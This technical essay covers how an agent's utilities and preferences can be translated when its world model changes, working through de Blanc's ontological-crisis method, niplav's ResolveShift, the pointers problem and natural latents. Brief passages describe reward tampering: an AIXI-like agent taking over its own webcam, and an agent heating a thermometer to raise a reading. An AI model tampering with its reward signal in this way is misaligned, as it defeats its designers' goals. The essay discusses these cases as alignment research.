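The result should be close to what the new model itself predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also predict similar observations. For each action, let T₀ and T₁ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the matrices of observation probabilities. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimise

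sum over actions of [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences between matching columns of two matrices. For probabilities p and an approximation q, this divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q). It is zero if p and q are identical and infinite if an outcome has zero probability under q but positive probability under p. The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, but de Blanc's explanation fits the version above.

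In a LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter complains that de Blanc doesn't explain why he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when p and q are swapped. The asymmetry seems harmless here, because swapping the two models, along with the two maps, leaves the total unchanged. The infinite penalty for ruling out what actually happens matters more, because it favours maps that spread their probability over several states, which are less likely to incur it.

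### The corridor that turned out to be longer

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

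Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that one might just about argue for stopping one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected. He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, where no small change helps but a better solution may exist elsewhere. The best of 10 runs gave this φ:

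| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Only new place 5 corresponds to old place 4, so the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent goes to the right end.

This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at an end, and both models agree about what that looks like. Suppose the goal had been to stand at the second place from the left. The old utilities would be 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the new ones

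0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0.

The translation has blurred the agent's goal. The agent will still prefer to stand in new place 2 if it can get there, but it now regards new place 3 as slightly better than a 50 per cent chance of reaching place 2 and a 50 per cent chance of ending up somewhere worthless. If it originally wanted to be one step from the left end, perhaps because there is a socket there, this is a mistake. If it wanted to be a third of the way along, the blur is more reasonable, because that point now lies between places 2 and 3. We can't tell from the old utilities or the models which it wanted.

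The map also poorly predicts movements in the middle of the corridor. A step right from new place 2 leads to new place 3. In translation, the agent starts at old place 2 and moves to old place 3, which ψ maps to new place 3 with probability 0.283 and to new place 4 with probability 0.715. A programmer who tested the translated agent only on the original goal would miss these errors.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. Since each column of a map has to add up to 1, the corridor requires 31 free numbers. Two models with 1,000 states each would require about two million, and a model with 1,000 states is still tiny. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms is premature, if not doomed.

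Sometimes the agent doesn't need to search, because the discovery that changes its model also shows how the old places correspond to the new ones. If the corridor agent had learned of an unnoticed place between old places 2 and 3, it would know that old place 2 is new place 2 and old place 3 is new place 4. It would then only have to decide what the unnoticed place is worth, which is an example of what Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering.

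### Changing the model more than once

When the maps are known, it doesn't matter whether the agent translates its utilities after every change of model or only once at the end. Let φ₁ map the second model's states to the first's, and φ₂ the third model's states to the second's. If we write the utilities as a row of numbers U₀,

(U₀φ₁)φ₂ = U₀(φ₁φ₂),

because matrix multiplication is associative.

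Suppose an assistant gives the Afghan restaurant a utility of 1, the Bangladeshi 0.7 and the Chinese 0. Its designers then replace these categories with "grill" and "curry house". A grill corresponds to the Afghan restaurant with probability 0.8 and to the Chinese with probability 0.2, so its utility is 0.8. A curry house corresponds to the Bangladeshi with probability 0.9 and to the Afghan with probability 0.1, so its utility is 0.73. A later model has a category of riverside restaurants. Half are grills and half are curry houses, so the category's utility is 0.765. Translating directly from the original categories gives the same utility. A riverside restaurant has a 45 per cent chance of corresponding to the Afghan, 45 per cent to the Bangladeshi and 10 per cent to the Chinese, and 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.765.

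So translation through known maps is order independent. It gives every new state a single number, so the resulting preferences can't form a cycle and need no repairs that could make the order matter. HodgeRank and EGEDmin failed the same requirement because they had to resolve conflicts between comparisons, and those conflicts depended on which options were present.

The guarantee disappears when the agent fits its maps itself. A map fitted directly from the first model to the third may differ from the product of two maps fitted along the way. De Blanc's corridor provides an example if the agent goes back to believing that there are four places. The first and third models are then identical, so a direct fit can match every place perfectly with itself, and the goal of standing at the second place stays at 0, 1, 0, 0. Going through the five-place model instead gives

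0, 0.851, 0.142, 0.

A further round trip gives about 0.74 and 0.24 for the two middle places. De Blanc notes that a round trip nearly recovers the original information. This is true of one trip, but the errors accumulate over repeated trips. An agent can avoid this by keeping its original utilities and fitting a new map from the first model each time. Like keeping the original arrows and repairing them afresh, this has the drawback that the agent must store a model it no longer believes.

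### Differences that behaviour can't reveal

De Blanc's requirement that labels not matter has a drawback. Suppose one room holds an original painting and another, which looks the same, holds a perfect copy. An agent can stay where it is or switch rooms. It assigns utility 1 to being with the original and 0 to being with the copy.

Suppose the agent adopts a new model that also has two rooms. Matching each room with its counterpart makes every prediction right, but so does swapping them. Both pairs of maps have a total divergence of zero, so the starting numbers of the hill climb determine which room the agent will value. If the new model has only one room, because no observation could distinguish the two, the best-fitting map gives that room a utility of 0.5. The agent loses its original goal, which may have been the only thing it cared about.

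People often value things they can't observe. The LessWrong post *The Pointers Problem* points out that someone may want a smiling stranger to be happy, not merely to look happy, and may care about people she will never meet. These are latent variables, which a person infers or assumes in her model of the world but doesn't observe directly. The pointers problem, as the post defines it, is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to these variables, and what "correspond" means.

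Even if she reasons perfectly, her choices don't show how much she cares about things she can't affect. If nothing she does affects a stranger in another country, the stranger's happiness cancels out when she compares her options, just as accuracy cancels out when annotators compare only equally accurate responses.

Asking a person to judge outcomes directly can also go wrong. In the post's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that the pictures barely show, so the person ranks it as high as the others. If some pictures show mass graves, probably in news coverage, the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

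Some latent variables in a person's world model have no counterpart in a better one. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist. An AI that adopts that person's world model will make bad predictions, but in a better model the person's goal doesn't refer to anything. *The Pointers Problem* describes this conflict as the main conceptual obstacle to making AI systems do what people want. It also gives grounds for optimism, since many human concepts pick out patterns that any good model would contain. Even an alien could notice that trees resemble one another and that examining one tree gives information about others.

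When a person's values depend on ghosts she no longer believes in, it seems better to ask how she would want to revise those values than to search for the nearest match in her new model. Suppose she has always tried to please her ancestors and stops believing that they survive death. She could drop the duties this involved, keep them all for other reasons, or keep only those she still thinks worthwhile. A map fitted to predictions can't show which response she would want, because she would predict the same observations whichever she adopted.

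### Markov decision processes

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* restates de Blanc's method for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. This model has states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for reaching each state, and probabilities for where the agent starts. The agent always knows which state it is in. niplav keeps de Blanc's comparison of transitions but compares starting probabilities instead of observations.

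This change helps with the painting if the agent knows that it starts in the room with the original. Matching the rooms the wrong way round would then place it with the copy. The starting probabilities would not overlap, making the divergence infinite, so the method rejects that match. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, both matches still fit perfectly.

The translated rewards are R₂ = R₁ᵀφ, which is the same average as in de Blanc's method if φ maps new states to old ones. But the post also uses φ to turn old starting probabilities into new ones, which is the opposite direction. The direction matters when a state splits. If an old state worth 1 splits evenly into two new states, each new state should be worth 1, because each corresponds entirely to the old state. The matrix that maps old states to new ones would give each only 0.5.

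niplav also proves that when the maps translate exactly, repeating any action earns the same average reward in both models, provided that we translate the starting probabilities as well. The proof assumes that a round trip changes nothing, whichever model it starts from. This is possible only if the models have the same number of states and the maps just rename them, so the result doesn't cover the corridor. It is enough, though, to require an unchanged round trip from the old model to the new one and back, which would also allow a state to split into identical copies.

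Markov decision processes can't represent every reasonable goal. In niplav's example, an agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other one. From the same starting state, "switch, switch, stay" and "stay, switch, switch" contain the same moves in a different order, so their total reward is equal whatever the rewards are. But the agent might prefer the first sequence because it visits the other state sooner. Most definitions of a Markov decision process include a discount factor, which solves this particular problem. If an immediate visit earns a reward of 1 and each step of delay reduces that by 10 per cent, visiting one step later earns 0.9.

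Discounting doesn't help when one consideration has absolute priority over another, as for a delivery robot that cares about speed only when two routes are equally safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which no single number per outcome can represent an agent's preferences, and the reward needs two numbers, compared in order of priority. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom. We could translate the two numbers separately with the same averaging formula, but small errors in the map would have large effects. If a fitted map gives one route a 0.001 probability of corresponding to an unsafe old state and gives the other route zero, the robot will always take the second route, however slow it is.

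niplav also proposes ResolveShift, which translates comparisons between options instead of utilities and can treat whole sequences of states and actions as options.

### Goals that never need translating

An agent whose goal concerns only its own observations can avoid the crisis. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which tries to maximise the numbers arriving on a reward channel. That channel stays the same even if AIXI's beliefs about atoms change.

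De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy for it. *Ontology identification* gives the example of an AIXI-like agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds, which would take control of its own webcam and show itself pictures. A goal defined on the signal also depends on the sensors staying the same. If engineers replace the camera with one that produces different data, the agent still needs a translation, which de Blanc lists as an open problem.

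Another objection is that the crisis may never occur. A commenter on LessWrong argues that an agent can never abandon its ontology if its utility function and its prior (its initial probabilities for every hypothesis it can consider) both use that ontology. The agent would either become increasingly confused or explain its new observations in the old terms, and its utility function would still apply in both cases.

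*Ontology identification* describes what this could look like. Suppose an agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms, and its utility is the amount of diamond, measured as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It then sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and may do nothing useful about diamonds in our universe.

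So the commenter is right that such an agent has no crisis, but its designers have still failed. From the outside, we couldn't distinguish it from an agent that believes in quantum physics and assigns the same utility to every quantum universe. The argument also doesn't apply to an assistant whose designers replace its model, or to a system that learns new representations during training. *Ontology identification* expects such changes to come from more efficient ways of representing diamonds, long before the system discovers new physics.

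An agent that makes diamonds should respond to quantum experiments by deciding that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and carry on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding and says there are no candidate formulas for it. That claim is too strong if de Blanc's method counts as a candidate, but his method covers only small, finite models.

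A formula might also decide questions we wouldn't want it to. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds, so if the old model predicted only chemistry, de Blanc's method would treat carbon-14 as carbon. That may be harmless for diamonds, but *Ontology identification* compares it to deciding whether to treat a chimpanzee as a person once we describe people in terms of brain regions and abilities. A chimpanzee has some of what we value in people, such as empathy, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. How much these differences matter is a moral question, which we can't answer by finding a good fit between two models.

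The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but only if it can still recognise a programmer, and it may have defined programmers in terms of atoms too.

### Concepts that any good model contains

Designers could avoid many of these difficulties by stating goals using concepts that survive a change of model. Some evidence suggests that such concepts are common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, observe that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. Neural networks appear to contain representations of many human concepts, and researchers have merged parts of different networks, which suggests that the networks represent the world in similar ways.

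To find out when this is guaranteed, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may use different latent variables to explain those observations. They require each agent's latents to satisfy a condition they call mediation, which means that once we know the latents, neither observation provides further information about the other. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latents determine hers, whichever latents he uses.

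They prove that she can be sure if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that each observation alone is enough to determine the latent. They call a latent natural if it satisfies both conditions. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, observed in two chunks that are far apart. We can determine the temperature from either chunk, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us no more information about the other.

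The proof has two parts:

- Suppose Bob's latents left the temperature open. The two chunks would still always have the same temperature, so one would still provide information about the other. Bob's latents would then fail to account for everything the chunks have in common, which contradicts mediation.
- Conversely, Bob is free to use the complete state of the first chunk as his latent, since it trivially accounts for whatever the chunks share. He could equally use the second. If Alice's latent has to follow from his in both cases, each chunk alone must determine it.

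This result helps de Blanc's temperature agent. If its quantum model predicts the two chunks as well as its classical model did, and explains what they have in common, the quantum model's latents determine the temperature, even if they don't include atoms.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two records agree about 98 per cent of the time. So any latent that explains both batches must nearly determine which side is more common. The coin's bias, for example, usually determines this unless the coin is almost fair.

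The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but an agent usually replaces its model because the old one predicted something badly. Wentworth and Lorell allow disagreement about other observations, so the theorem still applies wherever the old model predicted well. The guarantee also requires a natural latent, which many pairs of observations don't have. An exact one exists only if the two observations always agree on some quantity and are otherwise independent. The difference between the original painting and its copy isn't natural in this sense, because you can't tell which one a room contains by looking at it.

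The theorem also doesn't show where to find a concept in the new model. It guarantees that some function of the model's latents gives the temperature, but in a neural network that function might depend on millions of numbers. A designer could train a small model to predict thermometer readings from the network's internal activity. Even if the predictions were accurate, she would still have to check that the small model had found the temperature of the gas and not the reading on the thermometer, because an agent that maximised the reading could raise it by holding a match to the bulb.

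## Translating comparisons to new options and repairing the result

De Blanc's method requires a utility for every state and a complete model of what each action does. A booking assistant might have only a record of which kinds of restaurant a diner prefers and how strongly, and a designer's note on how the old categories correspond to the new ones. ResolveShift, the method from *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, suits this situation because it translates the agent's comparisons and then repairs any inconsistency in the result.

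### How ResolveShift works

The method takes an agent's preferences with their strengths, a translation map and a repair method.

1. For each old option, the map lists the new options that it turned out to be, each with a coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficients for one old option add up to at most 1.
2. Take each old comparison, and each pair of new options that its two sides map to. Multiply the old strength by both coefficients and add the result to the strength of the first new option over the second.
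3. Apply the repair method, such as HodgeRank or EGEDmin, to the new comparisons.

If c(i,x) is the coefficient from old option i to new option x, the new strengths are

w*(x,y) = sum of c(i,x) × c(j,y) × w(i,j) over every i and j.

When an old option's coefficients add up to 1, it has carried over completely. A sum below 1 means the old option was a partly confused concept, and all comparisons with it become weaker. Suppose a diner prefers "authentic" restaurants to chains with strength 2, and only half of what she meant by "authentic" corresponds to anything in the new model. If chains carry over completely, the strength falls to 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. A sum of 0 means the concept referred to nothing, as when someone wanted ghosts to be happy, and all comparisons with it disappear. niplav excludes sums above 1, which would mean that an option had turned out to be more real than the agent thought.

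The post's example is the agent who prefers land, air and water animals in that order and then learns a new classification. The coefficients are:

| | Mammals | Insects | Birds | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Air animals | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Water animals | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The post gives strengths of 1 for land over air, 2 for air over water and 1 for land over water. These break its requirement that the strengths of consistent preferences add up, since land over water would have to be 3. Perhaps the last two numbers were swapped, so this section uses 1 for land over air, 1 for air over water and 2 for land over water.

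The preference for land over air animals then adds 0.5 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.225 to the strength of mammals over birds. The preference for air over water animals adds 0.45 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.045 to the strength of birds over mammals, because a few mammals live in water. The net strength of mammals over birds is 0.18. The other pairs work the same way:

| | Over insects | Over birds | Over fish | HodgeRank score |
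|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| Insects | – | 0.225 | 1.305 | 0.375 |
| Birds | – | – | 0.405 | 0 |
| Fish | – | – | – | −0.675 |

The post's illustration marks a cycle of three in the translated preferences. This cycle exists if we record both directions of each comparison separately, because some strength runs from mammals to insects, from insects to birds and from birds back to mammals. Once we subtract opposite strengths, the cycle disappears, and the arrows rank mammals first, then insects, birds and fish. EGEDmin would not change that ranking. But HodgeRank puts insects above mammals, even though the translated comparison between them favours mammals and isn't part of any cycle. The post's original strengths of 1, 2 and 1 lead to the same reversal.

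### Why insects overtake mammals

If the old strengths add up, each one is a difference between two utilities, here 1 for land animals, 0 for air animals and −1 for water animals. Let T(x) be the total of the coefficients that new option x receives, and let M(x) be the average utility of the old options it came from, weighted by those coefficients. The formula for the new strengths then simplifies to

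w*(x,y) = T(x) × T(y) × (M(x) − M(y)).

Mammals have a total of 0.7 and an average of 0.57, while insects have a total of 0.95 and an average of 0.53. Since the totals are never negative, the direction of every new arrow depends only on the averages. So if the old preferences were fully consistent, the translated arrows can't form a cycle, but their strengths can still be inconsistent because of the factors T(x) and T(y).

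HodgeRank passes this distortion on to the scores. When every pair has been compared, an option's score is proportional to its total times the difference between its average and the average of everything carried over. That second average is 0 in this example, so the scores are proportional to 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.4 for mammals and 0.95 × 0.53 = 0.5 for insects. Insects come first, despite their lower average, because more of the old categories went into them.

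### Splitting an option

The problem is easier to see when one option splits and nothing else changes. The post has no such example, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the diner prefers the Afghan restaurant (A) to the Bangladeshi (B) by 1, B to the Chinese (C) by 1, and A to C by 2. HodgeRank gives them scores of 1, 0 and −1. The Chinese restaurant then turns out to have two kitchens, each with a coefficient of 0.5. A is still ahead of B by 1, but its strength over each kitchen is now 2 × 0.5 = 1, and B's is 0.5. The two kitchens have no comparison with each other. The new scores are

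A 0.75, B 0, each kitchen −0.375.

The order survives, but the diner's attitude to gambles doesn't. Before the split, dinner at B was exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. The equivalent chance of A, with either kitchen as the alternative, is now

0.375 / (0.75 + 0.375) = 1/3.

If someone offers her a 40 per cent chance of A and otherwise Chinese food, the assistant will now choose that over B. It would have refused before, and only the assistant's description of the Chinese restaurant has changed. With k equal kitchens, B is worth only a 1/(k + 1) chance of A, or 10 per cent for nine kitchens.

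Merging options has the opposite effect. If the booking service had listed C twice and then combined the listings, the merged option would have a total of 2, and B would be worth a 64 per cent chance of A instead of a 50 per cent chance.

Splitting an option can also change the order. Suppose the diner prefers A to B with strength 1, B to C with strength 7 and A to C with strength 8, and this time A has two kitchens. Each kitchen gets a score of 1.125, while B gets 1.5. The diner's second choice now ranks above her first because A is listed twice.

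niplav (2022), in an earlier version of the idea, sketches another split. An agent prefers mammals to birds and birds to fish, but counts dolphins as fish. It then learns to separate water mammals from other fish. Take strengths of 1, 1 and 2 again, and suppose that water mammals make up a tenth of the old fish category. Mammals beat them by only 0.2 and birds beat them by only 0.1. HodgeRank gives the land mammals 0.75, the water mammals 0.225, birds 0 and the remaining fish −0.975, so dolphins end up above birds.

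ResolveShift assigns a weak comparison to dolphins because only a small part of the old category went into them. HodgeRank then treats a weak comparison as a small difference in value, so dolphins must be nearly as good as both birds and mammals. Someone who liked mammals because they are mammals might welcome this result, but it happens for the wrong reason, since eels would get the same score if they were a tenth of the old category.

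The coefficients are used both for concepts that were partly confused and for concepts that split into several. Weaker comparisons may be reasonable for a partly confused concept, because a threat that turns out to be half imaginary is less of a threat. They are not reasonable for a split, since dinner from one Chinese kitchen is as bad as dinner from "the Chinese restaurant" was.

We can remove the distortion by dividing each new strength by T(x) × T(y), which leaves M(x) − M(y). In the example with the two Chinese kitchens, the scores go back to 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for each kitchen, and B is again worth a 50 per cent chance of A. Dolphins get the same score as fish until the agent says otherwise. Dividing in this way is equivalent to averaging the old utilities through the map, as de Blanc does, so if the old preferences were consistent, the new ones need no further repair.

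Averaging requires knowing how much of the new category came from each old one, but ResolveShift's coefficients record how much of each old category went into the new one. Dividing the coefficients by their totals gives the right shares only if the old categories were equally large. If there were ten times as many water animals as land animals or air animals, most mammals would live in water, their average utility would be −0.31, and they would rank below birds.

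### Early and late repair

HodgeRank fails order independence when a restaurant closes. niplav proves that it also fails when the agent's categories change. The proof uses an agent with a single preference, for a over b by 1. In the first shift, a becomes d with a coefficient of 0.28, and b splits into c (0.57) and e (0.43). The agent now prefers d to c by about 0.16 and d to e by about 0.12, and has no comparison between c and e. In the second shift, d turns out not to exist, e splits into f (0.34) and g (0.66), and 0.014 of c also becomes f.

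If the agent repairs its preferences only at the end, it has no comparisons left, because both involved d. HodgeRank then gives f and g a score of 0 each, under the usual convention of choosing the scores with the smallest sum of squares. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) also uses this convention.

If the agent repairs its preferences after the first shift, HodgeRank puts c 0.16 below d and e 0.12 below d, so the agent prefers e to c by 0.04. That preference no longer depends on d, so it remains when d is deleted. After the second shift, the agent prefers g to f by about 0.0004.

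According to the post, early repair retains a slight preference that late repair loses. But the agent never compared c with e, or had any reason to. It ranks e higher only because a smaller part of b went into e. In another of niplav's examples, an agent prefers a fruit to nothing and then learns to distinguish apples from tomatoes. The coefficients are 0.8 for apples and 0.2 for tomatoes, because a tomato is not a typical fruit. In the 2022 version, the agent prefers both to nothing, and they are incomparable with each other. With ResolveShift and HodgeRank, and a strength of 1 for fruit over nothing, the agent prefers an apple to nothing by 0.8, a tomato to nothing by 0.2, and therefore an apple to a tomato by 0.6. If "nothing" is then removed as an option, an agent that has already repaired its preferences still prefers the apple, while one that hasn't is indifferent. Indifference seems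 more accurate, since we knew only that the agent liked fruit.

Dividing by the totals removes the disagreement in both examples. Apples and tomatoes would each beat nothing by 1, so early repair would leave them tied as well.

### Could another repair method be order independent?

niplav conjectures that some repair method for preferences with strengths is order independent under ResolveShift, and leaves the question open. As stated, the conjecture seems to have a trivial answer. Consider the rule "be indifferent between all options". An agent that applies it after every shift ends up indifferent, and so does an agent that applies it once at the end. We might object that the rule's output isn't a proper ranking because everything is tied, but the proof about HodgeRank also lets it return a tie.

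Nobody would want this rule, because it destroys preferences that had nothing wrong with them. Elsewhere in the post, niplav lists a criterion called Identity, which says that a repair method should leave consistent preferences unchanged. The conjecture doesn't mention it. If we add it, the conjecture is false, and the diner with the two Chinese kitchens is enough to prove this:

- After the split, A beats B by 1, B beats the first kitchen by 0.5, and A beats the first kitchen by 1. These strengths don't add up, so any repair method has to change at least one of them.
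- Suppose it changes the strength of A over B. (HodgeRank reduces it from 1 to 0.75.) Now let both kitchens close.
- If the assistant repaired the preferences before the closure, the changed strength remains. It is the only comparison left, so it is consistent, and Identity forbids any further change.
- If the assistant waited, the strength of A over B is still 1. This is also consistent by itself, so Identity keeps it at 1.

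The two results differ. They also differ if the method changes one of the other two strengths instead and only the two options in that comparison stay open.

Allowing small differences in strength and requiring only the same order also fails, but the proof takes two steps. First, suppose a later model keeps B and combines parts of A and of one kitchen into a single new option. Late repair ranks B above the combined option exactly when the kitchen's coefficient is more than twice A's. Early repair can agree for all coefficients only if it puts A twice as far above B as B is above that kitchen. The same holds for the other kitchen. HodgeRank's scores do have these proportions.

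Now suppose the later model instead combines 0.2 of A and 0.9 of the first kitchen into an option x, and half of B and half of the second kitchen into an option y. Late repair puts y ahead by 0.025. Early repair puts x ahead if its scores have the proportions that the first step requires. So no method that satisfies Identity always gives the same order under early and late repair.

If an agent starts with consistent preferences, we can keep them consistent through every shift by changing the translation step so that we divide by the totals and count two parts of the same old option as tied. A repair method that satisfies Identity then never changes the preferences, so it doesn't matter when we apply it.

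An agent whose preferences are inconsistent from the start cannot avoid order dependence, even if options only disappear. Suppose the diner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any ranking must give up at least one of these preferences, say A over B. When C closes, an assistant that has already repaired her preferences no longer puts A above B. An assistant that waited until after the closure finds only her preference for A over B, which is consistent, and keeps it. Every repair method that leaves consistent preferences alone therefore fails order independence for some closure. That includes the rule of protecting older preferences, which met the requirement when the Chinese restaurant closed but would fail if the Afghan one closed instead.

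The assistant can still keep its own timing from affecting the result if it saves the original comparisons and translates them again after each change. De Blanc has a similar plan for utilities. He expects that in practice a programmer would write the utility function for one concrete ontology and that, before anyone turned the agent on, software would translate it to all the other ontologies the agent might adopt.

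### ResolveShift and de Blanc's method compared

ResolveShift needs someone to supply the map, whereas de Blanc's method finds it from how the states in both models respond to actions. ResolveShift does not use that information even when it is available. It could use de Blanc's fitted map from old states to new ones, because the map's coefficients add up to 1 for each old state, as ResolveShift requires. But for an agent that already has consistent utilities, de Blanc's other map gives the new utilities directly.

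ResolveShift needs much less computation than de Blanc's search. niplav shows that the translation takes time proportional to at most the number of old comparisons times the square of the number of new options. For 1,000 old and 1,000 new options, this is about 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications. Applying the coefficients to one side of all the comparisons and then to the other reduces the number to about 2 × 10⁹. De Blanc's search has no comparable guarantee. However, niplav's bound covers only the translation, and a repair with EGEDmin could take far longer.

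The post also claims that ResolveShift can express more, since its options can be whole sequences of states and actions. The method takes polynomial time in the number of options, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With two states and two actions, there are 2,048 possible sequences of ten actions, counting both starting states, and about two million pairs of them. For 20 actions, there are about two trillion pairs. Someone also has to specify what each old sequence corresponds to in the new model.

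*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of map called a linear ontology translation. This is a linear function that turns one ontology's description of each item into exactly the description another ontology gives. Suppose the assistant's old model recorded the total travel time to each restaurant, and the new one records walking time and waiting time separately. Adding the two recovers the old feature. If the diner's utility fell by 1 for each minute of travel, it now falls by 1 for each minute of walking or waiting. The restaurants keep their exact utilities, however many categories the new model sorts them into, so no comparisons need repair. The diner may dislike waiting more than walking, but her old preferences contain no information about that.

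ResolveShift is still useful because it can translate comparisons that are incomplete or contradict each other, even though niplav defines it for consistent ones. Averaging and substitution both need utilities. For an agent with incomplete or contradictory comparisons, dividing by the totals and repairing once, from the original comparisons, would avoid the worst distortions. The agent would still need a repair method, with all the faults that HodgeRank and EGEDmin have when options are added or removed.

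The method is also at an early stage. According to niplav, the post has appeared only on LessWrong and their own website, so it has not been peer reviewed. The post reports no test of ResolveShift on anyone's real preferences. It describes its treatment of changing world models as speculation, and niplav says in a comment that they would like to rewrite that part to make it more general.

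## Ranking options that the old preferences did not cover

A translation map only helps with new options that correspond to old ones. If a Danish restaurant opens and matches none of the diner's old categories, ResolveShift produces no comparisons with it. The assistant has to learn from another source how the diner would rank it.

### Adding and subtracting options

Hansson models addition and subtraction as functions that take the agent's current state and an input, which is the option to add or remove, and return a new state. The state changes only in response to an input.

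He represents the agent's state by a set of preference relations instead of a single one. The agent has a preference only if every relation in the set contains it. To subtract an option, we delete it from each relation. To add one, we replace each relation with all its possible extensions to the larger option set, leaving out any that break a consistency condition such as transitivity. If the relations are rankings, several properties follow:

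- After a subtraction, the agent has exactly the same preferences among the remaining options as before. If she subtracts several options, their order makes no difference.
- After an addition, she has exactly the same preferences among the old options, and none yet between the new option and the old ones.
- Adding an option and then subtracting it restores the original state.

Both operations therefore satisfy the restriction condition. The last property doesn't hold in reverse, though. If the Bangladeshi restaurant closes, subtraction deletes its place in the ranking, and addition can't recover that place when the restaurant reopens, so the assistant should keep a record of the comparisons it removes.

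Suppose the diner ranks the Afghan restaurant (A) above the Bangladeshi (B) and the Bangladeshi above the Chinese (C). The Danish restaurant (D) can go first, second, third or last. All four rankings are consistent, so consistency can't determine which is right. In general, a ranking of n options without ties has n + 1 places for a new one, or 2n + 1 if the new option may tie with an old one. If m options arrive at once, there are (n + m)!/n! rankings without ties that keep the old order, or 20 for three old restaurants and two new ones.

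The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar gap in revisions, where a new preference doesn't determine the whole ranking, and suggests including more information in the input. For an addition, the most direct information is a comparison with an old option. The assistant can ask whether the diner prefers D to B, then ask about A or C depending on her answer. Each question halves the number of possible places, so ten questions are enough to place D among 1,000 old restaurants. But if each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only 35 per cent of the time. Most errors will probably involve restaurants she likes about as much as D, so they won't necessarily put D far from its proper place.

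### Using gambles to find a utility

Suppose the diner's answers rank the Danish restaurant (D) between the Afghan (A) and the Bangladeshi (B). This ranking is enough to choose a restaurant, but not to decide whether to risk joining the Danish restaurant's waiting list. To decide that, the assistant needs a utility for D on the same scale as the old ones, which were 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C.

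As with the Bangladeshi restaurant, D's utility is the probability p at which dinner at D is as good for her as a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose p is 0.85. The assistant can find p by asking about the middle of the range from 0.7 to 1, then halving the range with each answer. After five questions, the range is less than 0.01 wide.

The method also works for options outside the old range. If D is better than A, the assistant looks for a gamble between D and C that is exactly as good as A. If this requires an 80 per cent chance of D, then 0.8 × u(D) = 1, so D's utility is 1.25. If D is worse than C, the assistant looks for a gamble between A and D that is exactly as good as C. If this requires a 20 per cent chance of A, then 0.2 + 0.8 × u(D) = 0, so D's utility is −0.25. The old utilities stay the same in both cases. Extreme options are harder to measure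 because a small error in the probability can change the utility a lot. If the gamble that matches A has an 8 per cent chance of D, D's utility is 12.5, but if the true figure is 12 per cent, it is 8.3.

A second gamble can check the result of the first. If D's utility is 0.85, she should be indifferent between D and an even chance of A or B, since (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. If she clearly prefers D to that gamble, either she misjudged one of the comparisons or her preferences violate the independence axiom, as in the Allais paradox.

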